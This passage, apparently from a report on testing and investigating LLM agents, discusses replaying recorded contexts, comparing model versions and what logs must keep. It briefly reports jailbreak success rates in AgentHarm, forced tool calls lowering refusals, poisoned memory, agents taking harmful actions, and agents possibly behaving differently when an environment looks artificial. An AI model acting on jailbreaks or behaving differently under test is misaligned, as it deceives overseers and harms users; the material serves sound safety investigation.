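Car and aircraft engineers have dealt with a similar question for decades. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) explain in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that these engineers traditionally assess a product where people will use it. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its grip because it handles frail people, while the same robot in a factory may mainly need a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy. A car industry standard does let engineers analyse a part separately from any particular vehicle. But when one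 of the three advised on an electric motor, this was harder than analysing a finished design, because the analysis had to cover every way a manufacturer might arrange the motors. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

The same engineering tradition also gives a good reason to test models, because engineers worry about common mode failures, in which many systems fail in the same way because they share a design. Nearly all the agents in the Index use one of three model families, so a flaw in one model can affect many products, and its developer can fix the flaw in all of them by fixing the model. By contrast, no improvement to a model would have removed the access key from PocketOS's code. O'Keefe's position seems the more useful one for agents, since both kinds of failure occur and they need different tests.

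Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, raise a different difficulty, which is knowing what a test of an agent measures. They argue that memory and tools don't change the underlying model, which remains stateless, partly random and sensitive to small changes in wording. If a user edits or shortens the text in an agent's context, the agent may behave like a different agent.

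This is right about the model, and the instructions that agents lost in compaction are a good example. But agents can still have lasting tendencies, because state outside the model, such as a poisoned memory, can be very stable.

Because of this randomness, one successful trial shows little. In AgentHarm, GPT-4o's average score on jailbroken tasks was 71% for a single attempt and 84% when only the most harmful of five attempts was counted. Agents are also sensitive to wording, so testers need to try several phrasings of the same task. If a developer changes the instructions, tools or memory, earlier results may no longer apply, even though the model is the same. Perrier and Bennett therefore want developers to measure an agent's consistency before, during and after its release.

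### Replaying a recorded context

Statelessness also makes agents easier to investigate than people, who can't go back to the moment before a mistake and decide again. If the scaffold saved the context x_t in which an agent did something harmful, an investigator can send x_t to the same model hundreds of times without repeating the rest of the run.

Sampling new outputs from the same context, x_t, shows how likely the action was at that point. If 3 of 200 new outputs are harmful, the true probability is probably between 0.3% and 4%, and the incident was an unlikely outcome. If 180 are harmful, the context had made the action very likely, and the investigator should find out how the run reached that context. Removing one email or one instruction from x_t and sampling again shows how much that text contributed. Anthropic used this approach to study how its models behaved in the 2026 test incidents.

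An investigator can also compare two versions of a model, with weights w and w′, by calculating

p_w′(bad | x_t) − p_w(bad | x_t)

Because the context is identical, the difference comes from the model. This difference doesn't show that the new version is safer overall, because x_t includes the old version's earlier actions. The new version might never have taken those actions, or it might cause problems elsewhere. Developers should also run both versions from the beginning.

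Sometimes an agent fails because of how its model and scaffold interact. Suppose a company updates both, and the share of failed runs rises from 2% to 12%. When it tests each update separately, 3% of runs fail with the new model in the old scaffold, and 2% fail with the old model in the new scaffold. Most of the increase appears only when the two updates are combined, so a team that tested only its own update would have seen little or none of it.

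A replay is valid only if the record is complete enough for the question.

| What to repeat | What the scaffold must have saved |
|---|---|
| One model call | The exact context, including the developer's instructions, tool descriptions, summaries and any reasoning sent back to the model; the model version; the sampling settings |
| The scaffold's response to that call | The scaffold's version, its permission rules and the credentials it held |
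| The rest of the run | Every tool result in order, and a copy of the files, databases and memory as they were at that step |
| The same output, word for word | The random seed, along with the server's software, hardware and batching |

The context has to be exact because a paraphrase may produce different behaviour. Settings that look minor matter too. When Andriushchenko and colleagues forced models to make a tool call, Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rate fell from 84% to 63%, so a replay with the wrong setting would be misleading. The last row is needed only to reproduce a particular output. Many fresh samples are more useful than one exact copy for estimating a probability.

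Investigators can check for errors or gaps in a record by feeding the recorded context and output to the model and looking at the probability of each output token. If the model gives a token in its own recorded output a probability of one in a billion, the record is probably wrong or incomplete. The cause might be a missing instruction, a different model version or a leftover cache on the server. This check requires token probabilities, which not every hosted service provides.

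Replaying the model doesn't explain why the scaffold allowed an action. To make this clear, Kasneci and Kasneci recommend recording the evidence behind each action, the rule that authorised it, and any sign of uncertainty at the time. Many users get much less than this. In the Agent Index, ten of the 30 agents provided detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, and another six showed only a summary of the reasoning. Users can't reconstruct the model's context from a summary, though the developer may keep a fuller log.

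Continuing a run beyond one call is harder. The investigator must not let the replayed agent send real emails or delete real files, so the scaffold returns saved tool results instead of running the tools. This works until the agent takes an action it didn't take the first time. That action has no saved result, so from then on the investigator needs a working copy of the environment. The agent may behave differently if the copy looks artificial.

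Complete records also contain whatever the agent read, including private email and passwords. Developers should remove live credentials, limit who can open the records and decide when to delete them. They should also store the records where agents can't reach them, since an agent could use a log of earlier runs as memory.
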